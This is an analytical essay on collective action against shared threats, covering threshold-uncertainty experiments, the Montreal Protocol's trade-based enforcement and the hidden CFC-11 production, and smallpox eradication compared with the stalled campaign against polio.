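Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether groups contribute enough to avoid a shared loss when they are unsure where the threshold lies. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Ten players each received €31 and could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Players made nonbinding proposals and pledges, then contributed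 once.

Ten groups played under each condition. Eight avoided disaster when the threshold was exactly 150 chips, and four did when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155. None did when the range was 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200. Hurlstone and colleagues call the 145–155 range "10% uncertainty" because it is a tenth as wide as the widest range, although it extends only about 3% either side of 150.

The sudden drop to zero follows from the payoffs. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of w chips, and contributions are already within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about 1/w. That reduction is worth €15/w to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back. An expensive chip costs €1, so a single player gains by buying one only if w is below about 16. With a range of 10, the chip is worth €1.55 to the buyer. With a range of 20, it is worth €0.80 to each of the ten players,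 or €8 to the group, but no individual has a reason to buy it.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted such a dividing line. When there is little uncertainty about how much effort will prevent the disaster, players mainly need to coordinate, because each wants to contribute if the others do. When that uncertainty is large, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by holding back. Their earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not undo cooperation. Fear of a catastrophe of unknown size can keep a group cooperating, as long as everyone knows how much effort will prevent it.

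Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help a group that started out uncertain about how much it needed to contribute. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute $0, $2 or $4. If the group's final total was below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. There were four treatments with ten groups each, and two of them included an unexpected announcement in round 6 that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

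| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The last column accounts for the computer drawing the uncertain thresholds at random, which meant that a group that gave $120 could still fail. The harm from uncertainty was statistically clear. The vague warning had little effect. The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, and this effect was also statistically clear, but with only ten groups per treatment, the rise in success from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

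Most groups with a precise warning still left themselves exposed. A total of $132, or $22 per person, would have made them completely safe. That was only $2 per person more than an equal share of $120, but just two of the ten groups gave that much. Pledges did not make up for the lack of knowledge either. Under wide uncertainty, players pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

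Real thresholds are rarely known to within 10%. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the safe limit of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. They doubt that early warnings will become precise enough, and they recommend that countries enforce agreements themselves, for instance with tariffs.

### From students to states and firms

Most of the players were students or other people on a campus, and they earned about €13 on average in Innsbruck and $20 in Perth, so their groups' success rate doesn't predict how often governments would succeed. The experiments are better evidence about which rules change behavior, because the researchers could change one rule at a time and compare the results.

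States have an easier task in some respects. They can negotiate for years, while players in most minimum-effort games cannot talk. Governments also decide as groups, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment by Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter in which teams coordinated better than individuals. The participants' background may matter too, since another experiment they cite found that Danes were more likely than others to reach the best outcome.

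In other respects, the experiments make cooperation easier than it is in reality. Players knew the payoffs exactly and saw the group's lowest effort after every round, whereas a government can conceal a weapons program. In the minimum-effort game, a careless player always earns less than each player earns when all are careful, but a firm that skips safety tests may earn more than it would if every firm were careful, if it reaches the market first. No player had a reason to want the disaster, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

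The most important difference may be that the players had repeated rounds. In the groups that could choose their partners, most players chose 7 from the start, but it took several rounds of exclusion to bring the rest up to that level. Each bad round cost a player less than one euro, whereas a civilization may not survive its first. The threshold games are more realistic in this respect because the loss comes once, at the end. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, but with a new technology, people may not know in advance how much precaution is enough.

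## The ozone layer: a treaty enforced through trade

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and most other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty has no police force, but its members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside it. This resembles the exclusion that made careless players in laboratory groups raise their effort, though here states withhold trade. Every country has now joined. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's United Nations office, reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Scholars still disagree about how much of the phaseout the treaty caused.

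### From a laboratory finding to a treaty

CFCs came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them after they escape. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms (Cl). The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃):

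Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom may destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages plants and animals.

Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States, which accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s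 to about 200. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

The negotiations that followed were partly a contest between industries. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts, while the European Community, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs, preferred to cap production capacity. American environmental groups had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make it regulate CFCs, so American producers faced national rules that their foreign competitors might escape. DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international limit in 1986. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

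### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, defining consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments therefore need figures only from customs offices and the few companies that make the chemicals, and do not have to count refrigerators or spray cans.

The first limits were modest, and the parties tightened them twice within five years:

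| Meeting | Required cuts in CFCs for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

They could move this fast because an adjustment, which changes the timetable for a chemical already on the list, needs no new ratification. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an adjustment, if they include a majority of both the developed and the developing countries. It binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus, so no one knows how an outvoted country would behave. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

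Three expert panels advise the parties on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes people from the industries that use the chemicals, who know which substitutes work. Governments often had reason to doubt a company's claim that no substitute existed, and the panel gave them a second opinion from engineers.

The restrictions on trade with outsiders came in stages. The 1987 text, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries still could, but these exports no longer reduced their consumption figure, so each ton they sold to an outsider left less for their own customers. The parties also agreed to list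 products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-parties. They considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and later decided that this was impractical. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year received an extra ten years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because they expected to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra cost to developing countries of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India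 in 1992. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the Fund, which has since supported more than 8,600 projects (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza et al., 2024, *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*). The Fund is a real example of side payments, which laboratory researchers have barely tested.

A country that misses a target comes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another party, the Secretariat, or the country itself can raise the matter. The committee usually negotiates a plan with new deadlines, which the full meeting of the parties approves. The meeting can offer help, issue a warning, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade with other members and to receive money from the Fund.

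### Barrett's tipping point

Protecting the ozone layer looks like a free-rider problem, because a country that keeps using CFCs still benefits when others stop. Barrett argues that the trade restrictions turned it into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

A simplified version of the model in Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, shows how. Suppose that there are 101 identical countries and that giving up CFCs costs each one 20 more than it gains from its own restraint. Trade with each partner is worth 1, and members and non-members cannot trade with each other. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins has k trading partners, and a country that stays out has 100 − k. Joining pays if

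k − (100 − k) > 20,

or k > 60. When nobody else has joined, a country that joins loses all 100 partners and pays 20 as well. When everybody else has joined, it pays 20 and keeps 100 partners. No membership and full membership are therefore both stable, and 60 is the tipping point between them. But if free riding were worth more than 100, no country would join however many others had, and the trade restrictions would achieve nothing.

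A treaty enforced through trade must avoid getting stuck below the tipping point. The Protocol could not enter into force until at least 11 parties representing two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to cut off trade with most of the world by themselves. Barrett explains that the threat to restrict trade was believable because, once most countries belonged, restricting trade with the rest cost members little and stopped CFC production from moving outside the treaty.

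Barrett and Dannenberg tested the importance of joint decisions in a laboratory game. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to make trade conditional on contributing to a public good. In the other, trade became conditional only if the number of votes passed the tipping point. Groups tried to link trade to contributions less often under the second rule, but they coordinated more successfully when they tried, and on balance they earned more.

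The best evidence from the treaty itself comes from Ulrich Wagner, who found in a 2015 analysis cited by Barrett and Dannenberg that early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify, as the tipping model predicts. There is little direct evidence of the trade restrictions' effect, because a threat that brings every country into the treaty rarely has to be carried out.

### What the United States stood to gain

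The EPA published these estimates for the United States in 1988, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The US makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, and a relatively low discount rate gave those deaths more weight. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

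The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that this is the main reason the treaty succeeded. A country that gains by cutting alone is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States and several others did cut before they had to. By contrast, prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol put its costs to the United States far above its benefits. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments may act on other considerations. His objection is a good reason not to assume that the EPA's dollar figures motivated the government, but with costs put at $21 billion and benefits in the trillions, opponents of the treaty had a weak case.

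Sunstein's explanation fits the United States better than it fits the countries that joined later. In the table, other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States, about a hundred times what its own cuts cost. It could therefore afford to help pay poorer countries to join, and it had a reason to threaten trade restrictions against those that refused. Self-interest explains why the first members wanted a treaty, but the trade rules and the Fund better explain why every country joined.

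The structure of the industry made agreement easier. Five companies produced all the CFCs made in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. These companies could also expect to sell the replacements. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when it saw no market for chemicals that cost more than CFCs, and resumed it in 1986 as regulation approached. Commercial substitutes for many uses arrived only after the treaty was in force. Regulation therefore helped bring about the substitutes, but CFCs would have been much harder to control if chemists had been unable to find any.

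According to Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues, some companies in Mexico and Thailand, which had more time to comply, adopted stricter controls than the treaty required to compete in developed countries. With technical help from Japan, Thai industries finished a year ahead of their national schedule.

### Russia misses the deadline

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's obligations and its CFC factories, but could not afford to replace the factories. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Belarus and Ukraine were in the same position.

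The parties accepted a later timetable on the condition that Russia report regularly and export its CFCs only to a few other former Soviet states. International money for conversion depended on its progress. Russia objected to the export limits but needed the money. Donor governments eventually paid, through the World Bank, to close the remaining factories, and Russian production stopped at the end of 2000. Before then, smugglers had sold Russian CFCs in the United States and elsewhere. A related 1997 amendment to the treaty, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires a party still producing a chemical for its own use after the phase-out date to ban exports of used and recycled stocks, which had been a common disguise for new production.

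Russia, one of the largest producers, therefore missed the deadline by nearly five years. Bargaining worked because its government wanted to comply but lacked the means. A government determined to keep producing would have been harder to bring into compliance.

### The hidden production of CFC-11

A more serious test began around 2012, when somebody secretly started making CFC-11, a banned chemical that had mainly been used in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it for years, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that old refrigerators and buildings were unlikely to explain the increase.

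The first clue to the source was that CFC-11 concentrations in the northern hemisphere had risen relative to those in the southern. Air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2019. They took measurements from Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, and used weather models to estimate where the polluted air came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because large parts of the world had no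 station close enough to detect it.

After the 2018 reports, China's government inspected foam and chemical companies, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 average. Eastern China accounted for most of the fall. Scientists exposed the secret production after it had gone on for about five years, and most of it ended within about another year.

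No country imposed trade sanctions on China over the episode. Exposure threatened the government's reputation, and China had accepted money from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories, including $150 million under a 1999 agreement. Beijing also had little reason to protect small companies that were breaking its own laws. Each of these gave the government a motive to act against them, so the episode cannot show which mattered most. It does show that the treaty depended on strong government inside China, since only Chinese inspectors could shut the factories.

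The delay was tolerable because ozone depletion is an additive hazard. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 4% of the roughly 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 the world emitted annually at the peak in the late 1980s. Montzka and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the damage to the ozone layer would probably be limited if emissions stayed down.

### How much damage the treaty prevented

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modeled a world without controls on ozone-destroying chemicals, assuming that production would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By then, summer sunlight in cities such as Washington would have caused sunburn in about five minutes. The hazard was serious, but the study did not estimate the effects on harvests or ocean life, so it does not settle whether civilization was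 in danger.

The difference between that world and the real one overstates the treaty's own effect. If the United States would have cut CFCs alone, emissions would not have grown by 3% a year for eight decades. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues acknowledge some uncertainty about how far the Protocol accelerated the reductions. But American cuts alone would have left developing countries free to expand their production just as refrigerators were becoming affordable there, and the EPA estimated that the United States could achieve less than half of the benefit by acting alone.

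### A central rule-maker without central enforcement

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) argues that voluntary cooperation becomes less likely as a problem grows and that large groups need a third party to intervene. It also names the Montreal Protocol as a success. The treaty seems at first to support the case for central authority, since a two-thirds vote can bind a country against its will and no country remains outside. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) likewise credits the treaty's record to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement, which a loose network of volunteers would have lacked.

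However, the third party that Jagers and colleagues have in mind need not be a government; it can be a trade association or a social movement. The states that needed regulating under the Montreal Protocol built the institution themselves and kept the right to leave on a year's notice. The meeting of its member states makes rules, but national governments enforce them with their own inspectors, customs officers and courts. Several international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out the Fund's projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. The scientists who caught the CFC-11 producers did not work for the treaty either.

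The Protocol is therefore polycentric governance with an unusually strong shared rule-maker. Its enforcement was also partly hegemonic, because access to American and European markets gave the trade restrictions much of their force. But the United States could not command China and India to join, and it had to help pay for their participation.

Barrett himself doubts that the method would transfer easily to a climate treaty, where he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were a small group of chemicals used in a limited range of products, whereas almost everything a country exports involves greenhouse gas emissions. Restricting that much trade would hurt the countries imposing the restrictions and make the excluded countries more likely to retaliate.

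### The Kigali Amendment

The parties have since used the same methods to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners as the treaty phased CFCs out. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut them by 80% to 85%, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047. Restrictions on HFC trade with countries that have not joined the amendment begin in 2033.

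The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that almost all have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. HFCs were a favorable case, since substitutes already existed for many uses and the same officials and companies had managed the earlier phase-outs.

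### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, as summarized by Carbon News, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

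The Antarctic ozone hole varies widely from year to year because of the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to NOAA (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds. It reached 10.5 million square miles in September. If ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, it would have been one to two million square miles larger.

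The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the old assumption that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay it by up to a decade. The parties could tighten the exemption, but that would mean regulating a growing chemical industry that has so far escaped the limits.

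Detection may be getting harder as well. According to *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026), WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Measured levels of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties asked for more analysis of that discrepancy and agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, about half of it left over from earlier years. But the Ozone Secretariat's account records no agreement on new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Another secret factory could therefore run longer than the Chinese ones did, particularly if it were far from the stations in Korea and Japan.

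## Smallpox: eradication that needed every country

Illegal factories in China made a banned ozone-destroying chemical for about five years without doing much lasting damage. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had no such margin for error, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, travelers could carry it to any other. The World Health Organization (WHO), which led the campaign, could not compel any government to take part. Yet the last natural case occurred in 1977, and smallpox is still the only human disease ever eradicated.

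The virus spread mostly through face-to-face contact. Its major form killed almost a third of those who caught it, and left most survivors scarred and many blind. *40 Years without Smallpox* puts the twentieth-century death toll at 300 million. In 1966, 10 to 15 million people caught the disease and 1.5 to 2 million died, according to Seymour's *Eradicating Smallpox*.

### Barrett's eradication game

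An infectious disease dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Let R₀ be the number a patient would infect if nobody were immune, and let p be the share of people whom vaccination has made immune. Each patient then infects R₀(1 − p) people, so the disease disappears if

p > 1 − 1/R₀.

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so more than 83% of people must be immune. The figure for smallpox was lower. Barrett points out in *Global Disease Eradication* that every country where a disease is endemic (constantly present) must pass the immunity threshold, so the lowest immunity level among them determines whether eradication succeeds. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease later returned from South Africa.

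This also gives countries a reason to finish together. Suppose the disease costs each of a hundred identical countries 10 a year, mostly for vaccination, and eliminating it at home costs 60 once. A country that eliminates it while others still have it saves only 1 a year, because it has to keep vaccinating against imported cases. If every other country has already finished, it saves the full 10 a year. At an interest rate of 3%, saving 1 a year forever is worth about 33 today, which is less than the 60 that elimination costs, while saving 10 a year is worth about 333.

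| Situation in the other countries | Cost of eliminating the disease | Value of the savings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still have the disease | 60 | 33 | −27 |
| They have all eliminated it | 60 | 333 | 273 |

Eradicating smallpox is a coordination problem like the minimum-effort game, because no country wants to act alone but each wants to eliminate the disease once the others have.

The last country may have less to gain. If the disease is mild there and the government spends little on it, eradication might save the country only 1 a year, and finishing the job would leave it 27 worse off. If it gave up, each of the other 99 would save 1 a year instead of 10, a combined loss worth about 30,000 today. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma that requires outside enforcement, but he also finds that rich countries may gain enough to pay for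 the work themselves. In this example, any payment above 27 would be enough. Ethiopia, one of the last countries with smallpox, was in a similar position. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox then circulating.

Cooperation is harder when countries only want to keep a disease rare. They have to vaccinate forever, and each benefits from its neighbors' efforts even if it does little itself. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) modeled 15 identical countries in this position and found that, without penalties for outsiders, a voluntary agreement was stable with only three members.

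India had a stronger incentive than the last country in the example. Barrett reports that eradication was worth about $150 million a year to India, mainly because fewer people fell ill, while the extra cost of eliminating the disease there was only about $17 million. India had tried to eliminate smallpox alone and failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Many poor countries were willing to eliminate the disease, and their main obstacle was that they couldn't do it by themselves. Smallpox is therefore a weak test of whether dispersed authorities can deal with a government that gains by refusing to cooperate.

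### A Soviet proposal and American support

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide, and his government promised 25 million doses of vaccine. The Soviet Union had recently returned to WHO after years of absence, and other governments were eager to show solidarity. WHO's assembly of member states approved the plan the next year. But in the early 1960s the program spent only about $500,000 a year, while a struggling campaign against malaria took a fifth or more of WHO's funds. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) nevertheless disputes the common view that the smallpox program gained strength only after the United States became involved.

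American involvement grew out of a plan to vaccinate West African children against measles. D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected that the countries could not afford to continue with a vaccine that cost $1.75 a dose. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents, so he and his colleagues proposed a program against both diseases. President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted a project for the UN's International Cooperation Year, approved $35 million for 18 countries over five years.

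*Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes how the global plan nearly failed in 1966. WHO's director-general doubted that eradication was possible. After three days of debate, the assembly approved a ten-year plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed. The budget was $2.4 million a year, or about $50,000 for each country that needed a program. The intensified campaign began on January 1, 1967, with Henderson in charge and a headquarters staff of about ten. Both superpowers later supplied vaccine and experts.

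### Costs and savings

The campaign cost about $298 million between 1967 and 1979. Countries with endemic smallpox paid $200 million, and international donors paid $98 million. According to Seymour, the disease had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year. At least $1 billion of that fell on developing countries, mostly through lost productivity, while rich countries spent about $350 million to keep the disease out. Vaccination also caused medical complications, which killed nine people in the United States in 1968.

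Barrett calculates that, at a 3% discount rate, the savings from eradication were worth about 450 times the international contribution. Including the endemic countries' own spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. An earlier estimate of his was 90 to 1.

A shared interest in eradicating smallpox did not guarantee adequate funding. Eradication saved the United States alone about $150 million a year. The country would have gained about fifty times its outlay even if it had paid the entire international share, so it had no good reason to wait for others. Yet during the first seven years, cash contributions from all donors together came to less than $200,000 a year, and Sweden later helped to fill the gap. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, suggests that the United States hoped others would pay, and that no group of voters gained enough to lobby hard for the money. He concludes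 that the effort very nearly failed.

### Searching for cases

The original plan was to vaccinate or revaccinate at least 80% of the people in endemic areas. Some Indian districts reported 90% coverage and still had outbreaks. Vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren several times, and missed people in slums and remote villages.

The intensified campaign gradually shifted to surveillance and containment, which worked in three steps:

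1. Health centers report every week how many cases they have seen, even if there were none.
2. A team goes to each outbreak, isolates the patients and looks for more cases.
3. The team vaccinates the patients' contacts and the people living nearby.

This method could stop transmission without first making most of the population immune. In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years. In Indonesia, workers showed schoolchildren a picture of a child with the rash, because children aged 8 to 12 usually knew which houses had the disease. Official reports in India often arrived too late, so 130,000 health workers searched from house to house, aiming to reach 90% of homes every two months.

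Henderson thought reliable vaccine was even more important than surveillance. In 1967, perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the program was seriously substandard. WHO arranged for Dutch and Canadian laboratories to test the vaccine and recruited experts to write a production manual, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the required standard. A new forked needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance and containment.

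The number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. India still had 188,003 cases in 1974, 86% of the world total, but recorded its last homegrown case in May 1975. Health workers found the world's last natural case in Merka, Somalia, on October 26, 1977. An independent commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

### Who was in charge?

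WHO could adopt regulations against the spread of disease, but it could not punish states that ignored them. The historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya has studied WHO's unpublished records from the smallpox campaign. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* (Bhattacharya, 2008) describes a patchwork of national and local programs that WHO's representatives often did not control. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* (Bhattacharya, 2013) explains that even WHO's own regional offices were largely autonomous and divided over eradication.

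The campaign in India shows how little power WHO had over governments. In 1967, when Indian officials were planning to cut back their program, WHO persuaded them not to by offering more aid. Foreign workers needed the government's permission to enter, and at one point the health minister froze their number. Bhattacharya (2007), in *Struggling to a monumental triumph*, concludes that India ran the campaign on its own terms for several years.

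The campaign was therefore polycentric. WHO set a common goal, tested vaccine, and shared methods that worked, while governments decided what happened on their territory. But India's campaign became more centralized in its last and hardest phase. In 1974, at WHO's urging, the Indian government put the program under the federal health ministry, with a special fund in Geneva. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi at times pressed state leaders to cooperate. Local officials still obstructed the work, but her intervention helped get resources to the remaining outbreaks.

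### Forced vaccination in South Asia

In January 1975 a search team found a large outbreak in Pawa Puri, a village in the Indian state of Bihar. Several hundred Jain pilgrims were visiting the village every day, and their community was averse to vaccination. Military police helped seal off the affected villages and protected the health workers.

Some workers used force. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* retells a case from Bihar the same year, which the historian Paul Greenough documented. Health officials and police broke down a family's door at midnight, held people down and vaccinated them. An American health worker later recalled breaking down doors and vaccinating crying women. Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017) argue in *Considering the “public” in public health* that the Indian program violated human rights through forced vaccination and quarantine.

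Bhattacharya answers that force was the exception, and that WHO's staff could not have used it without Indian politicians and police. Nepali Times also calls it uncommon. His reply is convincing about who held the power, since WHO had no police, but less so about how much the force mattered. Greenough found that official reports understated coercion, so its true extent is uncertain. Even rare coercion can be important when a single surviving outbreak could restart an epidemic, and Bhattacharya himself includes it among the measures that together ended smallpox in South Asia. Smallpox eradication did not need a world authority, but nobody can say whether it would have succeeded through persuasion alone.

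### Why polio has taken longer

The campaign against polio has the same weakest-link structure. In 1988, WHO's assembly adopted the goal of eradicating polio by 2000. The wild virus is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but progress there has stalled. Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by October 23, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan announced its twelfth case of the year on December 4, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026). It had 31 cases in 2025 and an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). Together, the two countries have already exceeded their 2025 total of 52 cases.

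Four of Pakistan's cases were in Bannu, a northwestern district where insecurity keeps vaccinators from reaching some children. Afghan officials attribute their country's rise in cases to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. A world authority that ordered Pakistan to vaccinate would still have to make Bannu safe for vaccinators.

Polio is also a harder disease to eradicate:

| | Smallpox | Polio |
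|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | Patients had an easily recognizable rash | Many infections cause no symptoms, and laboratories must confirm cases |
| Vaccine | One dose; freeze-dried vaccine could survive 37°C for over a month | Several doses of a vaccine that heat damages |
| Stopping vaccination | Possible after eradication | Difficult, because the live oral vaccine can itself cause outbreaks |

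In Nigeria, a virus derived from the oral polio vaccine caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and mid-2009. Injected vaccine made from killed virus avoids this danger, but it cost at least 20 times as much per dose when Henderson and Klepac wrote. The wild virus can circulate undetected for up to five years, so governments have to keep vaccinating long after the last known case. This delays the savings that make eradication attractive in Barrett's game. Polio was never among the 20 most serious diseases in most developing countries, so many of them had less reason than rich countries to make it a priority.

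### An easy disease to eradicate

Smallpox had no animal host from which it could return. Survivors were immune for life, and patients were usually too ill to travel once they became infectious. The historian Randall Packard, quoted in Nepali Times, thinks the campaign would probably have failed without such advantages. By 2013, smallpox was the only success among seven global eradication programs. Its eradication is therefore a poor guide to how well the same institutions would deal with a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear or has no vaccine.

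### The virus that remained in laboratories

Ten months after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it in August 1978. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Investigators concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, but nobody has established with certainty how it reached Parker.

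Most laboratories later destroyed their samples or handed them over. The declared stocks ended up at two sites, the CDC in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. WHO's members have repeatedly postponed destroying them. Supporters of keeping the stocks want to develop better drugs and vaccines, while opponents fear another escape.

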